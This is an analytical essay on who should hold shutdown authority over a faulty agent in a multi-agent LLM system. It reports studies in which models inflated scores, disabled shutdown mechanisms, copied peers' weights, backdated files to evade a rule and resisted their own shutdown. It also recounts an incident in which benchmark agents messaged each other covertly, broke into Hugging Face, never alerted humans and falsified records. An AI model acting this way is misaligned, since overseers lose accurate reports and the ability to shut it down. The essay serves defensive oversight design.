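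Better judges won't help if agents ignore problems they can see. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, and traced how each error entered and spread. Errors typically entered early, with the median error in the Who&When runs coming 18% of the way through.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven of these runs. In 41 they had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that some distances between gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

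The agent that made the error or its orchestrator flagged a problem in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in only three, for a total of 29 runs, or 31%. Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

These figures make agents look worse at catching errors than they are, because the sample contains only failures. Runs in which a peer noticed and fixed an error would have succeeded, so they wouldn't appear. Also, an LLM did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues haven't yet measured its agreement with human annotators. Still, a company that relies on peers to report each other should test whether they report what they see.

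Shutting down an agent and restoring it would often have failed too. Wang and colleagues judge that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it.

### Detecting failures while they happen

Dubey tested whether software could detect a failing agent during a run. Most of the faults, such as a corrupted document or a tool that kept returning errors, were inserted into live runs.

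An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 54.8% of failures and raised false alarms in 5.2% of healthy cases. It caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases with corrupted information. Newer models may do better.

Dubey also built lightweight monitors that learn normal behaviour from signals such as the wording of outputs and the choice of tools. They caught corrupted information that the judge missed, but a monitor trained on one model and used on another did little better than chance and raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. It worked much better after retraining on the new model. A company that changed the model behind its agents would therefore have to retrain such a monitor before using its alarms to isolate an agent.

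Simple checks were more accurate than the monitor where the task allowed them. One recalculated the agent's reported total from the data its tools had returned, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17%. On 120 new runs, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. Whether a rewrite of the payments module is sensible is harder to reduce to a calculation, but a simple check can still confirm that every order has a matching payment.

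A detected failure doesn't have to lead to removal. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, told it which check it had failed, and let it continue. This rescued 45% of the runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again.

Dubey's simulated results are separate because a program generated the signals directly and no LLM ran. A monitor caught 70.7% of simulated failures, with false alarms in 4.4% of healthy runs. Sending only suspicious cases to a judge assumed to catch 90% of failures kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would have made. When Dubey used the real judge's measured error rates in the simulation, the figure fell to 43%.

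### When healthy agents also make mistakes

In the theory of failure detectors, a correct member never crashes, so a single confirmed crash proves that a member is faulty. A confirmed mistake by an LLM agent is much weaker evidence, because healthy agents make mistakes too. Suppose one agent in 50 is degraded, and degraded agents make mistakes six times as often as healthy ones. An agent that has just made a mistake then has only an 11% chance of being degraded, even if the group has attributed the mistake to the right agent.

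Completeness and accuracy therefore have to be defined in terms of an agent's error rate. A complete detector would eventually suspect every agent whose error rate stays above normal, and an accurate one would never suspect an agent whose rate is normal. But even an agent with a normal rate will eventually have a run of bad results, so a rule based on a fixed number of recent outputs will never permanently stop raising false suspicions. This means the rule can't achieve even eventual accuracy, and the company can only decide what rate of false suspicions to accept.

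Suppose a multi-agent system divides each agent's outputs into batches of eight and isolates an agent if reviewers flag enough outputs in a batch. MeshHeal's reviewers flagged 4.4% of outputs from healthy agents and 88% from badly degraded ones. Assume that they would flag 20% of outputs from a mildly degraded agent, and that the flags are independent.

| Flags needed out of eight | Healthy agent isolated | Mildly degraded agent isolated | Badly degraded agent isolated |
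|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 5.6% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.0008% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

If seven healthy agents each produce 96 outputs a day, requiring three flags would wrongly isolate one of them about every three days. Requiring four would do so about every seven weeks, and requiring five about every four years. Any of these rules would eventually catch a mildly degraded agent, but the average wait would rise from about 40 outputs with three flags to about 770 with five, or about eight days of poor work.

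Real mistakes also cluster, since an agent with a hard task may fail several times in a row. MeshHeal compares each agent with peers on the same type of task to allow for this. Without that comparison, the agent with the hardest work would be the most likely to lose its place.

### The error rate that justifies isolation

Even an accurate estimate of an agent's error rate doesn't settle what to do about it. Let *e* be the agent's error rate and *e*₀ the normal rate of a peer that could take over its work. Let *L* be the loss from one mistake, *N* the number of outputs before the next review, and *I* the cost of isolating the agent until then. Isolation is worthwhile when

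*e* > *e*₀ + *I* / (*NL*).

Suppose an agent's peers err 5% of the time, the next review is 100 outputs away, and isolating the agent does as much harm as ten mistakes. The company should isolate the agent if its error rate exceeds 15%. If each mistake did ten times as much harm and isolation did the same harm as before, the threshold would fall to 6%. The threshold should therefore be lower for an agent that handles refunds than for one that drafts product descriptions.

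A higher error rate doesn't by itself justify termination, because isolation has already stopped the agent from doing harm. The decision should depend on how likely the agent is to recover. Let *V* be the value of getting it back instead of starting a new one, and *S* the value of the resources needed to keep its state and test it, in the same units. Termination is the better choice when the probability of recovery is below *S*/*V*. If saving the agent's knowledge of the project is worth as much as avoiding 60 mistakes, and the resources are worth as much as avoiding three, the company should terminate the agent only if its chance of recovery is below 5%.

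Termination also makes sense if isolation fails, for instance because G has found another way to write to the database. And if planted text has corrupted an agent's context, there may be little worth saving, and starting a new agent could remove the cause. That wouldn't help if the cause were G's instruction to make the tests faster, because the new agent would receive the same instruction.

Probing needs more care when an agent can do lasting damage. MeshHeal gives an isolated agent real tasks, which is safe when its output is just an answer that reviewers can replace. The engineers could instead test G on a copy of the repository, with no access to real payments, and restore its permissions one at a time. But unless G would work the same way outside the test, good results on the copy don't show that it has recovered.

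## Whether language-model agents will act against a peer

Suppose the engineers ask B to score G's work, and B knows that G will be shut down if the score is below 80. Even if B can tell that the work is bad, the engineers won't get an accurate score if B raises it to protect G. This would be an example of peer-preservation, in which a model acts, without being told to, to keep another model from being shut down.

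### Experiments on peer-preservation

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested eight models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.2, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5. Each worked as an agent at a company where doing its task properly would lead to the shutdown of a second agent, or to the loss of that agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The supplement to the team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the six tasks:

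| Task | Way to protect the peer |
|---|---|
| Grade the peer's finances, where a C means shutdown | Give a better grade |
| Score 20 of the peer's answers against a pass mark | Inflate the score |
| Do the same with access to the shutdown settings | Switch off the shutdown |
| Score the peer and shut it down if it fails, sometimes unmonitored | Obey only when monitored |
| Move recent files off a server that is closing | Move the peer's older weights too |
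| Clear the disk of a server that is closing | Copy the weights elsewhere first |

The agent also learned how well it and the peer had worked together. In the default set-up, a memory file described 47 rounds of games in which players could cooperate or exploit each other, and gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the peer.

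All eight models protected their peers in some of these ways. They did so most for cooperative peers, where rates reached 99%, but also for peers they recognised as uncooperative. Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, gives some results by model from an earlier version of the study, which covered seven of the eight:

| Model | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Disabled shutdown in up to 95% of runs and copied a trusted peer's weights in up to 97% |
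| GPT 5.2 | Inflated scores and disabled shutdown at moderate rates, but never copied weights |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Openly refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and said the peer deserved an appeal |

The percentages are the highest in any condition, so typical rates may be much lower. Haiku's refusal would also delay G's removal, but the engineers would know about it and could ask someone else, whereas an inflated score would leave them believing that G was fine.

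Other models besides Gemini 3 Pro also resisted their own shutdown more when they had a peer. Dietrich reports that Gemini 3 Flash tampered with its own shutdown in 2.3% of runs when alone and in nearly all runs when it had a peer. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found the same pattern in a separate experiment with four models. Self-preservation rose from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o. Of the four models, some overrode the shutdown, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied fully. A company could therefore choose its reviewers by testing candidate models with peers present.

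### How well the findings replicate

An independent replication covered five of the eight models, leaving out Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM 4.7. In most tasks, the models again protected a peer more when their past relationship with it was better. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Haiku were within ten percentage points of the original ones, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own set-up unchanged and also got results that didn't match the published ones. The provider may have changed the model in the meantime.

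The replication's write-up reports 50 runs per combination of model, task and relationship in the main text, but 100 in an appendix. Both numbers are small. If both studies used 50 runs and the true rate were 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 points between their rates. The replication is therefore good evidence that the effect exists and increases with trust, but weak evidence about its size.

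It also tested four of the models on a human employee, who would lose their job if the model gave a low score. The models protected people and AI agents to a similar extent, with no significant difference, though samples of this size could miss a moderate one.

More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In the Qwen 3.5 family, larger models tended to protect their peers less, though not at every step up in size.

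### What protection does to a vote

Another article in Fortune (2026) relays the Berkeley team's warning that agents might become reluctant to recommend shutdowns or report failures. Even a moderate reluctance could defeat a vote. Suppose all six of G's peers are honest, and each has a 90% chance of recognising that G is harmful. Some of those that recognise it still vote to keep G. If the votes are independent, the group removes G with these probabilities:

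| Votes needed | Nobody protects G | 20% of those who recognise the problem protect G | 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 94% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 78% | 26% |
| 5 | 89% | 46% | 7% |

A high threshold makes it harder for agents to collude to remove a peer, but it makes the group more vulnerable to peer-preservation. If agents that share a model protect G together, as they may, no threshold would help much.

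### Loyalty, reluctance to harm, or an artefact

The remedy depends on why models protect their peers. They may be loyal to other AI systems or to those they have worked with. They may be reluctant to harm anyone. Or the experiments may have led them to believe that the company wanted them to protect the peer.

The models protected human employees about as much as AI peers, so there is little evidence that they were acting out of loyalty to AI in particular. Loyalty to past partners is a better explanation, since protection increased with trust. But it can't be the whole explanation, because models also protected peers that had exploited them. A general reluctance to do harm would explain both this and Haiku's talk of an appeal.

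The experimental setup partly excuses the models' behavior. In the disk-clearing task, the company's notice didn't forbid copying files elsewhere first, and a careful employee might well have saved a large model before wiping the disk. The default prompts also told agents that they couldn't ask for clarification. The agents were shown the memory file for no obvious reason, so a model might treat the trust score as something meant to affect its decision. In experiments on a model's own shutdown, Schlatter and colleagues found that small changes in wording had large effects.

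Confusion doesn't explain everything, though. The replication used another model to classify Kimi K2.5's reasoning and found that in 99% of the runs where Kimi misbehaved, it had noticed a conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead. In a run described in the follow-up's supplement, the company's rule was to move only files updated in 2025 or later. Gemini 3.1 Pro understood the rule well enough to get around it by changing the date on its peer's weights before moving them. Its final report disclosed the change and gave the peer's high trust score as the reason.

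The follow-up varies the set-up to separate the possible causes:

| Change to the experiment | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The policy states that the company no longer needs the weights, or the user forbids moving any files | Unclear instructions |
| The peer comes from another company's model family, or is fictional | Loyalty to the same model |
| There is room to save either the peer's weights or a human partner's files, and both partners have a score of 9.5 | Loyalty to AI over people |
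| A customer database takes the place of the weights | A habit of saving anything valuable |
| Chats about weather and travel replace the trust games | The trust score as a hint |
| The prompt no longer urges the agent to keep working without permission | Pressure to act independently |

The paper's full title describes models as resisting "in defiance of user instructions", which suggests that unclear wording isn't the only cause. The choice between peer and human also had some unplanned outcomes. In some runs, models avoided choosing by moving other company files to make room for both. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer transactions that the company needed to keep.

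The team also repeated the two file tasks in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, harnesses that developers use for real work. In 16 runs, agents noticed that the supposed weights were almost entirely zeros, but the researchers saw no major change in the agents' behaviour.

The evidence best fits a reluctance to harm others, especially trusted partners. The scenarios probably exaggerate how often this reluctance would override an instruction in ordinary work. In a vote on G, a score inflated out of kindness does as much damage as one inflated out of loyalty. But hiding that G is an AI, or which model it runs on, would do little to prevent inflation out of kindness.

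### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI had many chances to report or stop one another, though this was not an experiment designed to test whether they would. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, and some had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Some of them found a way to leave messages for each other, began looking for ways to cheat, and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems.

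Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% joined in.

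Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. Between three and six considered alerting people, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some raised the problem on the message board, treating the group as the authority.

About 95% of the 1,200 agents in the attack ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they read the same messages, so their decisions about whether to alert someone were not independent. Adding agents to a group like this does little to raise the chance that one of them will alert someone. If each of the 1,200 had had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the probability that none would was about one in 170,000.

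The seven agents might do better in some respects than those in OpenAI's test. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and hadn't asked the agents to watch one another. Agents that looked for ways to cheat were also the most likely to find the board, so the 1,200 may not have been typical of the tens of thousands OpenAI started. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this benchmark can fall more than 100-fold with the harness and instructions the company uses for ChatGPT.

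Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so their investigation relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that took part in the incident. They found errors in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the agents had also falsified small parts of their own records, mostly as tests. A peer that judged an agent by such records could be misled too.

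### When agents obeyed HOLD and VETO

The agents developed their own ways of restraining each other. They posted HOLD to make others wait, VETO to block a proposal and STOP to halt an activity, mainly to avoid interfering with shared work. The two reports describe mixed results:

| Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An agent preparing to copy data asked the others to HOLD | Others waited for its permission |
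| An agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner, and a peer posted VETO | It didn't send the email |
| An agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, and a teammate announced a countdown before replacing it | Nobody objected, and the first agent accepted the change when it returned |
| An agent proposed a riskier step and allowed about 40 seconds for a VETO | Nobody answered in time, and it went ahead |
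| One agent's activity was blocking the others' work, and they asked it to pause | It ignored them |

A VETO worked when the agent proposing the action had asked for one and was prepared to wait. Nothing enforced it, and it could block an action but not remove the agent that proposed it. Objecting to one act also didn't make an agent a reliable guardian. The agent that vetoed the email, which it considered a way of manipulating a person, had also been the first to find working Hugging Face passwords and a way into the company's servers.

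Agents could also lead each other to abandon restraint. One paused because it doubted that it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Agents could not be sure who had sent an order, either. After one accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action, some began to sign their messages. At least 19 published keys, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

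OpenAI describes some agents that called the activity unethical and left, and a few that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Leaving kept those agents out of the attack but did not stop it, and the group then had fewer members who objected.

### Agents persuaded to risk their own runs

The agents that readily helped one another also pressed one another to take serious risks. Some experiments could give the group useful information about how OpenAI scored the tasks, but only if an agent risked failing its own task or losing its run. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left.

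One recruit agreed, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent reminded it that its score was probably already worthless, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it had made a commitment. The recruit appears to have gone through with the experiment. Another agent still had a very large budget and at first thought the trade was poor, but gave in after others told it to sacrifice its run. In an earlier case, an agent volunteered for a risky test and never reported back, and the other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

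These agents gave more weight to helping the group than to any one member's survival. This doesn't fit a simple account of peer-preservation, in which models try to keep other models running. In the seven-agent group, B might therefore protect G from the engineers but urge G to give up its place for the sake of the project.

### Removal votes in simulated societies

On Emergence AI's Emergence World platform, ten agents live in a simulated town for weeks and can talk, trade, steal and vote. According to the developer, the platform requires 70% approval for a proposal to pass. The accompanying paper, *Emergence World* (2026), adds that a separate administrator agent carries out whatever passes, including the removal of a resident, and never acts on its own initiative. The residents can therefore vote to remove a peer but cannot enforce the decision themselves.

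In one case, after the town's government and the agents' relationships had broken down, an agent called Mira cast the decisive vote for her own removal. She wrote in her diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The vote shows that an agent can support its own removal, but not that the removal was justified. Mira could cast it only because the rules let the accused vote. In the seven-agent group, a 70% threshold requires five votes. If G could vote and opposed its own removal, five of the other six would have to support removal, so two protective peers could save G. If someone persuaded E to vote for its own removal, only four other votes would be needed.

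Emergence AI also compared towns that ran on different models. In the town where every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour. On average, fewer than six of the ten residents voted on each proposal. Support in three of the other towns ranged from 55% to 85%. These figures come from one run and cover proposals of every kind, so they don't show how Claude agents vote on removals. But if agents approve nearly every proposal, whoever writes the proposals effectively makes the decision.

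Agents can also be very reluctant to approve a removal. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes five agents that share a fishery and can write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the hardest version, fishing can't support all five. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, and then voted them down. A removal law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the member who would have to go, and 55% of the time when the same removal was deferred. In the deferred case, voters could still read the program, and they described the removal themselves.

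The two figures don't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of leaving out the name. The members at risk were also not harmful, so reluctance to remove them is easier to defend than reluctance to remove G. Still, a company that wants its agents to act against a bad peer could have them agree on the grounds for removal before any of them is accused.

### Games in which agents vote each other out

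Models vote against each other when a game requires it. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, who remove one player each night. By day, everyone discusses who the werewolves are and can vote to exile a suspect. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games, each with eight LLM agents: two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who secretly learns one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect a player. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers' side won 10, and 20 ended without a winner.

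The agents' suspicion often fell on the wrong players:

| Role | Average suspicion from others |
|---|---|
| Villager | 47.9% |
| Werewolf | 53.3% |
| Seer | 55.1% |
| Doctor | 60.8% |

By the end of a game, villagers on average suspected the seer (53.7%) and the doctor (51.7%) more than the werewolves (46.0%). After the first night's removal, four of the other six players are innocent, so a villager voting at random would pick an innocent player two-thirds of the time. Votes based on these average suspicions would do no better. But the scores by role cover only 324 statements, about as many as ten games would produce at the reported average, so they are less certain than the results of the 100 games.

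The honest seer and doctor attracted suspicion partly because they withheld information. Suspicion of the seer averaged 57.2% before it revealed what it knew and 48.5% afterwards. An agent with confidential instructions from the engineers could look just as suspicious to its peers, which is another reason to hear from the accused, or the engineers, before a vote.

*Multi-agent KTO* (2025) records a game with both human and AI players in which a false accusation nearly succeeded. On the first day, the players exiled the real seer. On the second day, a werewolf posing as the seer claimed to have identified a villager as a werewolf. Three players voted against the villager, but five voted out the impostor.

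Removing players is part of these games, and the werewolves have to lie to win, so the results are better evidence of how well agents identify an opponent than of whether they would shut down a colleague. Agarwal and colleagues' games also used models from 2025 or earlier. But their games suggest that models will vote to remove a player when that is clearly part of their role, so willingness alone would not make peers good judges.

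### Hiding the accused and other remedies

Dietrich proposes hiding a model's identity from its judge. His design is for TRUST, a system in which three agents assess political statements and a supervisor combines their assessments. The supervisor would see each agent's role, such as "critical advocate", but not the name of the model in that role. The system would store the names separately so that people could check the decision afterwards. Dietrich kept the roles visible because the supervisor needs them to interpret the assessments.

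He has not tested the idea, and the best evidence for it comes from debates between agents rather than from shutdowns. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that agents treat an answer differently depending on whose it is, and that removing identity cues reduces this bias. If the cues remain, the bias can grow as agents debate for longer or with more peers.

Keeping G anonymous would be harder in the seven-agent group. G is the only agent working on the speed of the tests, so its changes would identify it even without a name. Even if G's model were hidden, B would still remember working with G, and in the experiments models protected a peer more when they had cooperated with it before. The company could instead give the case to a judge that has never worked with G and has no access to the group's messages. This should reduce the problem but may not remove it, since models also protected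 peers they had reason to distrust.

Another option is not to tell the judge that its scores could lead to a shutdown. The Berkeley team measured score inflation against a baseline in which the same model did the same scoring task but no document mentioned shutdown. If the prospect of shutdown causes the inflation, a judge that isn't told about it should score close to that baseline. B could therefore report whether the payments module works, and a separate rule could decide whether the result justifies isolating G. A capable judge might still infer what its report was for, especially after seeing earlier reports lead to shutdowns.

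The company could measure the problem in its own reviewers by giving them the same bad work with and without a shutdown threshold and comparing the scores. Dietrich suggests a similar test for models that behave well only when watched, using identical inputs with and without signs of monitoring. Such tests need many runs. If reviewers pass bad work about half the time, the company would need roughly 1,600 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference.

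The company should also tell agents that reporting a harmful peer is part of their task, and give them a direct way to reach an engineer. In the Hugging Face incident, agents said they stayed silent partly because they had neither. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible. This training might have helped the agent that accepted another agent's GO, but a model that distrusts its peers may also ignore a justified warning about G.

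None of these measures helps if every agent in the group prefers to stay silent. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it now uses, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, even if none of the 1,200 agents had reported the others. It made that estimate after the event, when it already knew what to look for.

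## The possible holders of shutdown authority compared

Reporting a harmful peer helps only if someone has the authority to act on the report. To compare the five candidates, suppose that G starts overwriting the payments module at 10:00, B notices at 10:05, and the engineers next check the project at noon. A quorum needs votes from four of the other six agents, and either engineer can act alone. A party counts as corrupted if an attacker controls or deceives it.

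| Holder | When G stops | Corrupted parties that can force a removal | Corrupted parties that can block one | Cost of a mistake | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Within minutes of B's complaint | 1 | 1 | One agent lost, or several if the supervisor repeats the mistake | The engineer in charge of the supervisor |
| Any one peer | 10:05 | 1 | 6 | One agent lost, with every peer able to make the same mistake | The engineer in charge of the accuser |
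| Quorum of four | When the fourth voter is free and agrees | 4 | 3 | One agent lost, and weaker protection against liars | Nobody in particular, unless the company names someone |
| G itself | At once or never | 1, if it can persuade G | 1, G itself | Lost work if G stops needlessly, continuing damage if it doesn't stop | The engineer in charge of G |
| Engineers | Noon, or sooner with an alarm | 1 | 2 | One agent lost, or hours of damage if they act late | The engineer who decides |

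If both engineers had to agree, an attacker would need to corrupt both to force a removal but only one to block it. The numbers don't measure how hard each party is to corrupt. If the voters share a model, for example, one planted message might win all four votes.

The last column lists people because nobody can hold an AI system to account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Australian government report by Reid and colleagues, points out that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, and recommends assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance. Assigning it in advance matters most for a quorum, where four agents share the decision and no engineer makes it.

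### The argument for peers

The argument for giving peers the authority has three premises:

1. Peers notice a fault first, because their own work depends on the result.
2. The harm spreads faster than people can react.
3. Whoever can recognise a fault in time to limit the harm should have the authority to stop the agent.

B, C and D notice early that their code no longer works, but they may not know why. The engineers might have ordered the change, or G might have built on a mistake by F. Peers also don't always report what they notice, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

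That incident supports the premise about speed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company used LLM agents to analyse. However, the first warning came from Hugging Face's own detection system, which uses LLMs to sort through security signals and was outside the attacking group. A fast response may therefore require a machine, but not necessarily a peer of the agents being shut down.

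The third premise is the weakest, because the need for speed doesn't justify every kind of shutdown. Suppose a fault like G's happens once a month, each minute of it costs the shop $50, and a peer would act 115 minutes before the engineers. Giving peers the authority would save $5,750 a month. Suppose peers also stop a healthy agent by mistake 60 times a month. If each mistake is a short pause that costs $20, the mistakes cost $1,200 a month, and the authority is worth having. If each is a termination that destroys $500 worth of project knowledge, they cost $30,000, more than five times the saving.

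The premises about speed therefore support letting a peer block G's changes at once, but not letting it terminate G, because the damage stops as soon as G can no longer make changes.

### One peer or several

A quorum protects an agent from a single mistaken or malicious accuser. This protection depends on voters making partly independent mistakes and on fewer than four of them being corrupted. Both conditions are doubtful when the voting agents share a model, as the earlier calculations showed.

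Discussion can make the voters even less independent. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Kraidia and colleagues in which one persuasive adversary joined a debate between agents. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of the group moved towards a false answer. A quorum of four offers little protection if one member can persuade three others. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the agents' first answers from one another and varying the order in which they contribute.

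A quorum is also slower. If each of G's six peers is busy with a long test run 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least four are free in only 74% of cases. In the other 26%, the vote has to wait for a test run to finish, even if everyone agrees that G is harmful.

### The argument for a supervisor

A supervisor can make one clear decision without a vote, and the group can't end up with conflicting membership lists. The supervisor also assigned each agent's task, so it can check whether rewriting the payments module was part of G's. If the supervisor is reliable, it seems the natural holder of the authority.

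The supervisor knows the tasks, but it also has a conflict of interest. It told G to make the tests run faster and didn't say that G must keep them all. If that instruction caused the problem, the supervisor would be judging the result of its own mistake. It might blame G and give the same instruction to a replacement.

The main weakness is the assumption that the supervisor is reliable. If the supervisor crashes, nobody can remove G. If the supervisor's judgement gets worse, every agent is at risk, and the tests of MeshHeal showed how badly a whole system can perform under a degraded manager.

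An attacker can also capture a supervisor without breaking into it. F has no right to stop E, but it can ask the supervisor, which does. Reid and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem, in which an agent with a permission uses it on behalf of one without. LLM agents are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend checking the authority for each sensitive action when the agent takes it. The supervisor should therefore investigate F's message as a complaint rather than follow it as an order.

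The company could use a conventional program as the supervisor. F couldn't persuade the program with a plausible story, but the program also couldn't judge whether G's rewrite was sensible. It could enforce precise rules, such as a spending limit, and leave the other cases to someone else.

### The argument for the agent itself

G has more information than anyone else about what it is doing at a given moment. It may be halfway through moving payment records from one table to another, and killing its process could leave some records in both and others in neither. An agent that stops itself can finish or undo the operation first.

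These are good reasons to involve G in how it stops, but not to let it decide whether to stop. To make that decision, G would have to recognise its own fault, and it thinks it is doing a useful clean-up.

The harness could give G 60 seconds to finish or undo its current operation, then cut its access whether or not G was done. A malicious agent could use that minute to do more damage, so the harness should allow only steps that belong to that operation. If there were signs of an attack, the harness could skip the delay and accept the risk of leaving the operation half-finished.

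### The argument for people outside the group

The case for giving shutdown authority to engineers outside the system starts with their independence. They don't run on the agents' model or depend on G for their own tasks. They can also find out what the company wanted and answer for the decision afterwards. The argument assumes that they have enough information to judge and enough time to act.

Outsiders can easily lose this independence. An engineer who reads only G's summary may repeat G's mistake, and so may an outside monitor that runs on the same model as G. Outsiders also have their own interests. For example, an engineer who promised faster tests by Friday has a reason to accept G's explanation.

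The harder problem is reviewers' capacity. If the seven agents each produce 96 outputs a day and an engineer spends two minutes on each output, reviewing one day's outputs takes more than 22 hours. Reid and colleagues write that when agents produce more than people can check, reviewers start to trust the system too much, become less attentive after repeated requests, and approve work by reflex. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need to judge the work.

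The report suggests setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the agents create more work than that, the company should slow them down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reviewers could also look only at serious or unusual cases, but then they depend on whatever selects the cases. An alarm would shorten the delay. If B's complaint alerted an engineer who answered within 30 minutes, G would stop by 10:35 instead of noon.

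### Matching the power to the harm it can do

The company can divide the authority so that actions that are harder to reverse require more scrutiny:

| Measure | Who can order it | Effect on G | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Any one peer | Can't change files or data for 15 minutes | Automatically |
| Isolation | Four of the other six agents | Also receives no tasks, but keeps its state | When an engineer ends it |
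| Eviction or termination | An engineer | Loses its place in the group or its process | Readmission after eviction, but no return after termination |

A pause here is a short isolation that ends automatically. The platform would enforce all three measures, so that no agent would need administrator access.

The earlier threshold, *R* / (*R* + *K*), shows why the measures need different amounts of evidence. *R* is the loss from acting against a healthy agent, and *K* is the loss from leaving a harmful one alone. Suppose that leaving G alone until noon would cause a loss of 90 units if G is harmful.

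| Measure | *R* | *K* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 | 90 | 1.1% |
| Isolation | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Termination after isolation | 60 | 3 | 95% |

*K* falls to 3 in the last row because an isolated agent does no more damage and uses only the resources needed to keep it. Once G is isolated, the engineers have time to investigate, so the argument that people are too slow no longer applies. But if the isolation failed, for example because G still had a password to the payments database, *K* would be high again and the engineers would need to act quickly.

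The morning might then go as follows:

1. At 10:05, B pauses G, and the platform alerts the engineers.
2. C, D and E each test the payments module without seeing B's assessment. By 10:15 all three have voted with B, and the platform isolates G.
3. At 10:35, an engineer reads the log and finds that G's instructions never told it to keep the tests.
4. The engineer restores the old module, corrects the instructions, and tries G on a copy of the code before deciding whether to let it return.

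G would have had five minutes to do damage instead of two hours.

### How graded powers can fail

F could keep E paused all day without a vote by pausing it again every 15 minutes. F could also pause all six other agents at once. To prevent this, the company could limit each agent to two pauses a day. Two colluding agents could then keep E paused for at most an hour a day.

The limit also applies to honest agents. If F and G were both harmful, A to E could together pause G for at most 150 minutes. That would last from 10:05 until after the engineers' noon visit, but not overnight, and using all 150 minutes on G would leave no pauses to use against F.

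An attacker may need only one well-timed pause. If E checks refunds for fraud, F could pause it for 15 minutes and send through a batch of false claims. The platform should therefore hold refunds while E is paused or have another agent check them. More generally, a pause does little harm only if the rest of the system can safely do without the paused agent for a while.

If a paused agent couldn't accuse anyone, agents would also have a reason to pause each other first. F could silence B by pausing it just before B reported F. A paused agent should therefore still be able to send complaints and vote. G could then retaliate by pausing B, but the daily limit would apply to G as well.

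Weak evidence can also seem stronger as a case moves from one measure to the next. If F pauses E twice and its accomplice does the same, E has four pauses on its record, and voters may conclude that something is wrong with it. Voters should see the evidence behind a pause, but not the number of pauses or who ordered them.

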